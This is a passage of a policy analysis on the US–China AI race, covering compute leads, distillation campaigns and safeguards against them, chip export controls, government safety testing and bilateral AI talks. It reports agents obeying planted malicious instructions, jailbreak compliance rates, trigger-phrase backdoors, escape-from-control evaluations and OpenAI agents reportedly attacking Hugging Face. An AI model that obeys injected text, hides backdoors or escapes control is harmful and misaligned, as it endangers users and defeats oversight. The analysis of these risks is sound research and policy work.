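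Capability tends to rise by a similar amount each time compute doubles. Sixteen is four doublings (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), so each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4, or 3.25 months. For any ratio R between American and Chinese compute, the predicted lead is:

3.25 × log₂ R months

Distillation recovers 6.5 months, which is equivalent to two doublings, so 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

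The formula assumes that both countries use their compute equally well. If Chinese companies learned to get twice as much from each chip and American companies didn't copy the method, the predicted lead would shrink by 3.25 months. ChinaTalk considers this unlikely, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and should find more improvements. Chinese discoveries also spread to American companies.

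The estimate for distillation is less secure. IFP based it partly on experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 model, and little other evidence exists. In one DeepSeek experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. A model that is already close to the frontier may gain much less from each example than a small model, which has a lot to learn from a large one.

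Distillation is only one way to benefit from a leader's work. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind. A Chinese company can wait until training data gets cheaper, read about a technique that an American company has already proved, or obtain secrets from spies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* uses AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as an example of how quickly ideas spread. A small academic team came close to reproducing the system within seven months, with little public information to work from.

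ChinaTalk therefore suspects that drafting as a whole gives China more than 6.5 months. This is hard to reconcile with the two months it adds for unreleased American models. If the real gap is nine months and the compute advantage is worth 13 months, drafting as a whole recovers only four. Both of ChinaTalk's adjustments can be right only if the compute advantage is worth more than 13 months.

Other estimates provide little independent support. Saif Khan, an AI policy researcher, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, but he has also written on AI policy for IFP. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have trailed by a few months so consistently that copying must be the cause, but a steady ratio of compute would also produce a steady gap. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without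 Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions. On the present evidence, distillation could account for well over or well under half the gap.

### How distillation works

In general terms, a developer that wants to copy part of another model's ability goes through five steps:

1. It gets access to the stronger model through paid accounts. If the owner doesn't serve customers in its country, it may use resellers or open accounts under false identities.
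2. It sends the model an enormous number of tasks of the kind it wants its own model to perform. It records the answers, any reasoning that the model displays and, in programming, each edit and command.
3. It throws out the bad examples. This is easiest in mathematics, where it may know the right answer, and in programming, where it can run the code.
4. It trains its own model to predict the recorded text, much as it would train the model on text from the internet.
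5. It may then improve the result with reinforcement learning of its own.

The method saves compute because the follower can learn from the finished model and skip most of the trial and error of reinforcement learning. American companies now spend much of their compute on that training, in which a model makes many failed attempts before it learns what works.

A follower that trains its model on a leading model's outputs, a method called distillation, still needs chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that the copy's ability depends partly on how many outputs the follower collects and how much compute it has to train on them. The forum also warns that the follower can reproduce the abilities without the safeguards. The Washington security think tank CNAS (2026) describes how distillation can supply data for several stages of training. Distillation uses the model's outputs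 rather than its weights, so a follower can copy much of a model's ability even if the company protects the weights perfectly.

### The disputed campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on programming tasks that the model performs by itself. Wildeford and Bearman note in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and used outside routers to get around its restrictions. In April the White House accused mainly Chinese actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale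 campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Anthropic's September report described collection on a much larger scale, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba collected more than 151 million of those in three months, in a campaign that targeted software engineering and long tasks.

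These numbers come from a company that wants Congress to make such campaigns illegal, and a count of messages doesn't show how much any model improved. Chinese models also measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is some further evidence of copying, though a model could also learn to misidentify itself from AI-written text on the open internet.

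Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) instead defends distillation as a widely accepted industry technique. That is true in general, since companies routinely use their large models to train smaller ones. The American companies object to competitors distilling their models without permission and through disguised accounts.

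ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has taken a third position. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* recounts that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling anyone else's models. One report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. LatePost, a Chinese outlet, reported that he argued copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance overtake it. The ban suggests that distillation was at least a serious temptation. His reasoning matters to the race because a company that depends on copying has difficulty passing the company it copies.

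Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses, which makes failed attempts expensive. It claims that early evidence shows distillers collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data, at a possible cost to Anthropic of 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI claims that its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

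Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detects, so the true fall may be smaller. Even a true fall of 90 per cent would leave 18 million messages over five months, slightly more than the total that alarmed the company in February. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Programming is hardest to protect because customers have to see the edits and commands the model produces. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the safeguards.

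### What each kind of restraint would cost

ChinaTalk distinguishes two forms of American restraint. The government could limit what goes into new models by restricting compute or the use of AI to automate research, or it could let companies keep building but make them test each model for longer before release.

The IFP formula gives a rough estimate of the disadvantage caused by restrictions on compute. Extra costs also matter, because a company that pays more for each training run can do less training on the same budget.

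| Lasting change for American companies | Loss of lead |
|---|---|
| Training costs rise by 2 per cent | About 3 days |
| Training costs rise by 10 per cent | About 2 weeks |
| Compute falls by half | About 3 months |
| Compute falls by three-quarters | About 6.5 months, or all of the present lead |

Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten that safety rules would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model, which corresponds to the top row. He considered bills such as California's SB 53 and put the cost of safety testing at $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train a model such as GPT-6. People who work at AI companies told him to allow ten times as much for complexity, staff and delay, which brings the figure to 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for possible future rules on outside audits and on checking where chips are. In his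 example, a country that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could still train one 9.8 times as large.

Alexander even doubts that the effect on the lead would be negative, because SB 53 makes companies disclose how they secure unreleased weights, and technology that locates chips would help to catch smugglers. But he didn't estimate the effect of a mandatory wait or a limit on training. Some safeguards also exceed his 2 per cent figure. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August uses about 20 per cent extra compute. If it applied to all of an American company's work, the formula would give a loss of just under four weeks.

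Restrictions on compute would therefore reduce the American lead by less than "every month counts" suggests, as long as they are temporary or allow for growth. If American compute stayed at a fixed level while China's kept doubling, each Chinese doubling would cut the lead by another 3.25 months. A complete stop would reduce it even more. Chinese companies could copy the last American models but nothing newer. On IFP's figures, they would pass those models between 6.5 months later, if they kept up their present pace, and 13 months later, if they had to rely on their own research.

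The effect of limits on automated research is harder to estimate because IFP based its formula on a period when people did most of the research. Suppose that AI can double the speed of research, that American companies agree not to use it for this purpose, and that Chinese companies reach the same ability 6.5 months later and do use it. The Chinese companies would then gain a month on the Americans every month and catch up after another 6.5 months. The restriction could therefore last about 13 months before the Americans lost their lead, or longer if China's shortage of chips slowed its experiments. A restriction lasting a few months would not need China's agreement, but a permanent one would.

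### Longer testing before release

Longer testing works differently because it also delays followers, who can't distil a model until they can use it. ChinaTalk argues that if learning from American models saves China about six months, and American companies hold back their models for an extra six, the gap between the two countries may barely change.

IFP's figures make it possible to check this. The table assumes that American companies currently release models as soon as they finish them, that all copying depends on released models, and that Chinese companies can stay within 13 months of the frontier by themselves.

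| Extra delay before release | Age of the best released American model | Time by which China trails the American laboratories | Lead among released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 9.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 13 months | 4 months |

The claim holds for the first 6.5 months of delay. Each of those months deprives China of a month of material to copy, so the lead in released models stays the same and the lead inside the laboratories grows. After that, more delay can't reduce China's copying any further, so every additional month shrinks the lead in released models, which is the one customers and governments see. If distillation matters less than IFP thinks, that lead starts to shrink sooner.

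Theft of model weights could undo much of this. A Chinese laboratory that stole the best American weights would jump ahead by 6.5 months if there were no delay for testing, and by 13 months if testing delayed release by 6.5 months. Longer testing therefore makes theft more valuable, even as it reduces the opportunities for distillation. The laboratory could run the stolen model without monitoring or safeguards and use it to produce unlimited training data, though it would still need chips to run the model at scale. It also wouldn't necessarily learn how to build the next model.

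Whether a long delay is wise thus depends on how secure the weights are. Security that stops criminals may be enough for a model that anyone can already rent, but a model a year ahead of anything in China is worth an intelligence service's effort to steal. Karnofsky doubted that Anthropic could protect its weights against that kind of effort in time without something close to a pause. A government that orders longer testing should also help companies guard the models being tested and limit how many people and organisations can access them.

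Delaying a release also doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, since the company can use the unreleased model for its own research. For this reason, ChinaTalk doesn't count such a delay as pacing. The delay gives testers more time with each model, but the next one may be further along by the time they finish. Amodei's proposed wait before internal use is meant to address this problem.

A delay might also push Chinese companies to do what Zhang wants and develop more of their own methods. They would probably fall further behind at first, but they might become harder to slow down in the longer term.

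### Controls on chips

Safety rules restrain American developers, but export controls also restrain Chinese ones by limiting their access to advanced chips and to what they need to make their own. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Since December 2024 American rules have also banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need.

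These restrictions have had a large effect on production. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that Chinese chipmakers will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. If Chinese companies had to rely on domestic chips and couldn't copy, a ratio of 50 would give the Americans a lead of about 18 months by IFP's formula, in the middle of the range that Anthropic wants. This estimate is rough because the ratio compares annual production rather than chips in use.

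The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* goes further, claiming that closing every loophole would produce a lead of years. By the same formula, even a two-year lead would require about 167 times China's compute and no copying.

Chinese companies get most of their computing power from American chips. Some buy them legally, including more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year that fall just below the legal limits. Others smuggle them. One network replaced the Nvidia labels on top AI chips with those of an invented brand, and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion.

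Enforcing export controls can help. After the US government threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. But tighter controls also give Chinese companies more reason to copy other models through distillation, which Chan told Congress is one of the ways they improve their own models when they lack compute. Restrictions on chips and defences against distillation therefore work better together than separately.

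Renting has been the biggest gap in the export controls. An October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't clearly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for the chips then moved from China to its neighbours. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home.

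The US Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad, if their owner starts renting such access to Chinese companies. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

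The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the top of Epoch's assumed efficiency range, 750 H100s would take about five months to repeat the main training run of DeepSeek-V3, which is now two years old. The limit is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips at one site to train a frontier model. The company could still rent fewer chips at each of several unconnected sites for experiments, or hide its ownership.

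Early reports suggest that tighter access is having an effect. Tom's Hardware summarises reports by Reuters and Bloomberg that Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases because it has fewer advanced chips, and that data centres in the region have spare capacity. The new rule's 90-day period has barely begun, so it is too early to credit the rule with much. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the department will judge applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how many licences the government grants.

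The rule may be vulnerable in court. The department used to advise that export rules didn't cover the sale of computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported a bill to give it this power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this support implies the department thought it needed the legislation. The department now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

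The government has sometimes loosened its controls too. In January it approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, although Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying it. Alexander cites an IFP projection that selling China advanced chips could cut the American compute advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. By IFP's formula, that would shorten the American lead by about 7.5 months, compared with three days for the safety rules he considered. Yet Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was at the White House. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned shortly before the November rule, defended such sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That dependence might have some value in the long run, but the argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that every month counts.

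### When would a lead be large enough?

Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, doubts that better numbers will settle the matter. When she visited Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would make the United States comfortable with pacing. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from the policies they supported that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

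Qian thinks people judge the race by much more than the gap between models. They infer that China must soon catch up because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, trains many engineers and has access to a great deal of surveillance data. She answers each point. Most of the electricity goes to industry, and power can't replace missing chips. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese accounts for only about 1.1 per cent of web content, so laboratories in both countries begin by training on much the same material. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

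Sacks's own statements support her. In an earlier interview, quoted in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, he put the American lead at perhaps three to six months. His later estimate was longer, at six to nine months, but he still thought the lead too short to give up.

Wanting a larger lead can be rational. Estimates of the gap range from three months to ten, and a government that mistakes a short lead for a long one may not be able to recover. A comfortable lead could also disappear quickly if AI begins to speed up its own development. But these reasons justify only a limited reserve. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at least give a purpose for extending the lead, which they propose as a way to buy time for managing risks.

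A government could meet Qian's objection by announcing in advance how large a lead would make it start slowing down, and how it would measure that lead. Anthropic's paper mentions a lead of 12 to 24 months but includes no commitment to slow down once it is reached.

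## Government testing institutes and the US–China talks

Government testers produced some of the estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones. If both governments accepted the same tests, they could at least agree on what their models can do, and perhaps on what would make a model dangerous. But each government also wants its own country's models to win customers, and can easily use published test results to discredit competing models.

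### The institutes since Bletchley

Britain convened the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China joined the United States and 26 other countries in declaring that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, backed testing new models before release.

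Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with the companies' agreement. That November, nine countries and the European Commission formed an international network of such bodies. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to learn how to get comparable results. Later exercises covered more languages and then AI agents. Close allies needed practice before they could compare scores, so the United States and China should expect to need more.

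Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June 2025 the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Commerce Department told it to look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. The network also took a new name, which refers to measurement and evaluation. The change from "safety" to "security" may barely show in Chinese translation, because the word *anquan* means both. But CAISI's new instructions gave it the job of evaluating Chinese models as well as working with American developers.

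China has no close equivalent. In February 2025 a group of existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents Chinese AI safety work internationally. It doesn't belong to the network.

### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek trailed in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The largest gaps were in security. CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey those instructions as agents running on American frontier models. When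 testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts the model about eight months behind the frontier on a combined measure of capability. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* notes that it was also the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed. The British institute tested the same model only on cyber tasks and put it four to seven months behind. The two results are compatible, since a model can be closer to the frontier in one field than in general, but politicians can quote whichever figure better supports their position.

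UK AISI and CAISI jointly published a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after its release. According to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the best American models, which the assessment didn't name. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can turn the flaw into a working attack. That is only part of what an attacker does, because someone has to find the flaw first. Moonshot planned to release K3's weights four days after the assessment was published, so the governments could warn defenders beforehand, but they had no power to delay the release.

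These evaluations have several weaknesses of method:

- Readers can't repeat a comparison with unnamed models, or check whether an average hides one strong model and several weaker ones.
- An American product may come with filters that a set of downloaded weights lacks. For a company that plans to run the weights itself, the bare model is the right thing to test. For someone choosing between two finished products, it isn't.
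- Like Epoch's index, CAISI's measure of capability covers only publicly released models.
- The 2025 evaluation also scored how often models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, and found that DeepSeek's did so four times as often as American ones. Censorship is a real defect in a model. But CAISI put it in the same report as jailbreaks and hijacked agents, which made the security findings easier to dismiss as politics. If a Chinese institute scored Claude for repeating the positions of the US government, few Americans would accept its findings about Claude's safeguards.

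The security results are harder to dismiss than the other results because an agent that hands over its user's passwords is a problem for Chinese customers too.

As a Chinese reader might have feared, Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, presented the 2025 evaluation as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI has also agreed to help evaluate AI for federal purchasing, according to NIST, so its judgement can affect sales. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published a joint report that likened Chinese open-weight models to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. The report found that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

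That finding is plausible. A developer could train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a rare phrase, and a tester who never typed the phrase would see nothing wrong. But Chinese officials could point out that the same is true of American models. If a bad result counts against a Chinese model but a good result doesn't count in its favour, a Chinese developer has little reason to submit a model for testing. Reassuring figures about the American lead have similarly done little to change the perceptions described in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

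Chinese critics have mostly attacked the motive for these assessments rather than their results. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carries a Chinese translation of a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, which wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. The Chinese editors call the report a product of confrontational thinking and describe its list of threats as a means of lobbying the state to suppress China. Their suspicion doesn't refute any particular result, but some suspicion of the 72-hour deadline is justified. The Kimi K3 assessment took about a week and was still preliminary. Three days is enough to run automated benchmarks but leaves experts very little time to look for dangers that no benchmark covers.

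According to the same translated report, DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 per cent on a test of practical virology, compared with a human average of 22.6 per cent. This should worry both governments, because a Chinese model that could help someone grow a virus would endanger Chinese cities at least as much as American ones.

### What Chinese developers test for

Unlike the United States, China already requires testing before release. A company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must assess it and register it with the authorities. The national standard for these assessments lists 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that offends "core socialist values". The company tests the AI with questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

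A 90 per cent pass mark may be tolerable for offensive text, but it would be far too low for help with weapons. If a model refuses nine dangerous requests in ten, and each attempt is independent, a user who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. The rules show that the Chinese government can make developers test their models, but they are poor evidence that the developers test for catastrophic risks.

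Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. Zhipu was among the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments in 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. By METR's count at the end of 2025, none of the three had published a frontier safety framework. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a domestic set of commitments that includes red-teaming. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the closest Chinese counterpart to the Western frameworks. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models against these lines and reported that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. However, most of the models belonged to other developers, which had not promised to stop at the laboratory's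 lines.

The record improved in the autumn of 2026. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, an opinion column, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, of which only 3.6 per cent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. She then lists what leading Chinese companies had done in recent weeks:

- Tencent published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model that included independent tests for frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
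- DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages.
- Alibaba added guardrails to its new flagship and kept a more powerful version closed.

Moonshot's change is the most interesting because it reduced an ability that customers might want. This also suits an open-weight developer better than adding a filter, because users who run the model themselves can remove a filter but would have to retrain the model to restore the ability. The change came after British and American testers found that K3's safeguards didn't block offensive requests. The published result may have influenced Moonshot, but nobody has established this, and the company may have been responding to Chinese regulators or worried customers.

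The other items are weaker evidence of restraint. Thorbecke doesn't report what the outside testers found or whether any company delayed a model because of their findings, and Alibaba may have kept its best version closed to charge for it. But the list does show that several Chinese developers now consider tests for catastrophic risk worth paying for, which makes it harder to argue that only American companies bear the cost of testing.

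Chinese policy is moving in the same direction. The September edition of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework explicitly covers loss of control, and officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. A Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early, measurable components of the ability to escape human control. Officials in Beijing may take that result more seriously than anything CAISI publishes because it didn't come from an American agency.

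### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Discussion of AI then lapsed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) wrote that the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed plans for a first meeting, and Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the meeting as the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI.

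The Chinese account suggests that the meeting that followed was not only about AI. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held trade talks in New York. The summary in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions in a single sentence that the two teams also discussed AI. This appears to be the session that Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls the countries' first AI dialogue.

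Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments then published lists of what the leaders had agreed. Neither list mentions testing. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the American fact sheet announces a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November. *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Wang, 2026) summarises the Chinese list, which contains the same two items but calls the technology AI.

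Testing first came up publicly on 10 November, when Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state agency. This was only one side's expectation. He also said the governments were still setting up the incident channel.

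| Date in 2026 | In writing | Said by officials |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 September | Both governments: a dialogue, with another round in or by November, and an incident channel | China's foreign minister: the two should jointly prevent misuse of AI |
| 10 November | No joint text | Bessent: expects an exchange of practices for testing models before release |
| 19 November | Chinese summary: Xi says the two should coordinate on AI risks and keep AI under human control | |
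| 20 November | No joint text | Trump: he and Xi will set "joint guardrails". Bessent: they agreed that people must be involved in major military operations |

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, which reports what Xi said the two countries should do. That sentence records no agreement, and no reply from Trump on the subject.

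Trump and Bessent made larger claims the next day in Washington. Trump announced the joint guardrails but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that both leaders agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. No written statement from the summit includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. The reported agreement is broader than the 2024 nuclear pledge, but that pledge was in writing. In Shenzhen, the two leaders did issue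 a written declaration with Vladimir Putin that a nuclear war must never be fought, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

Neither government has announced that the November round of the dialogue took place or that anyone exchanged testing practices. Trump and Xi discussed AI that month, and an official could count their conversation as the promised round, but there is no public sign of a working session between technical staff. Thorbecke, writing on 1 December, says only that AI safety talks "were supposed to take place" alongside the summit. The staff may have met privately, but by early December the talks had produced a promise to keep talking and a channel that neither side had declared open.

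### Rivalry around the table

Each government entered the talks while trying to weaken the other's position. The US Commerce Department issued its rule on renting advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). When Bessent announced the agreement on military AI in an interview, he also called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, concludes that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

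Chinese commentators have also used the talks as propaganda. Before the Washington summit, some claimed that the Trump administration had asked for a dialogue because it feared losing the race (Asia Times, 2026). In July Xi launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which many analysts see as a rival to an American-led coalition on chips and AI, according to The Business Times' *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries moving further apart at that summer's international meetings. If each group of countries adopts its own tests, a developer could pass one set and fail the other, and neither side would have to accept the other's evidence.

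The talks can still be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 while they were still building missiles. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chan considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

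### What shared testing can do without trust

In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that cooperation can be narrow. The United States would benefit from containing an AI-enabled cyber incident before it spreads through shared software, even if it does not trust China, share its best models or slow down. The main obstacle, they say, is that a developer or government that reports a failure makes everyone safer but bears the embarrassment alone and may reveal its weaknesses to attackers.

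The incident channel is the most promising part of the September agreement, but its value depends on whether warnings are believable. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent inside a power company's network and think an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. Washington then calls to say that the agent escaped from a test. If Washington would always make this call, whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack, Beijing learns nothing from it. If Washington would always call after an accident but after only one in five attacks, Beijing can raise its estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 to 83 per cent. A warning is harder to fake if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything and includes the information needed to shut the agent out, because a real attacker would undermine its own attack by sending it.

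The government can send such a warning only if it knows about the escape. In July, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face nine days before OpenAI concluded that it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. During those nine days, the government would have had no warning to send over a hotline. California's and New York's laws also allow days for reporting, so domestic monitoring and reporting rules limit how quickly any message could reach Beijing. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify.

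Shared definitions would also help with testing. In China, "testing before release" currently means mostly checks on content required by the country's rules, while in the United States it means mostly voluntary tests for cyber and weapons risks. If the two sides agreed on how to describe, for example, an agent that can copy itself to another computer and keep running, each could report whether its models met that description without revealing how far their abilities went beyond it or how the developer built them.

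Some exchanges are more likely to give away secrets than others. A rival could train its models on a set of difficult biology questions, or learn from it which steps in making a weapon are hardest. Methods for getting the best performance out of a model in a test may also improve it as a product. A published ranking shows those who are behind how close they are, and in some models of AI races, that knowledge is itself a danger. But neither country gives up much by describing how it records an agent's actions, how it checks whether a model has recognised a test, or who has authority to stop a training run.

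Shared evidence of danger could matter most. In the game with two stable outcomes, evidence of danger made restraint possible only if both players believed it, and each government has reason to discount the other's tests. They could address this by running the same test separately. Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights, so American testers can examine them without asking permission. Chinese testers currently can't do the same with the best American models, because the weights aren't public and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China.

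The US and Chinese institutes could each run an agreed set of tests on one open-weight model from each country and publish their results and methods, as the allied institutes did with Llama. Both sides would have equal access to the models, and neither would have to reveal a secret, because anyone can already download them. If the results matched, neither government could easily dismiss a dangerous finding as propaganda. If they differed, the testers would have a technical disagreement to resolve, which is easier to discuss than each other's motives. But because the tests would cover only public models, neither government would learn what the other's laboratories had built and not released.

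## Proposals for verified limits on training between states

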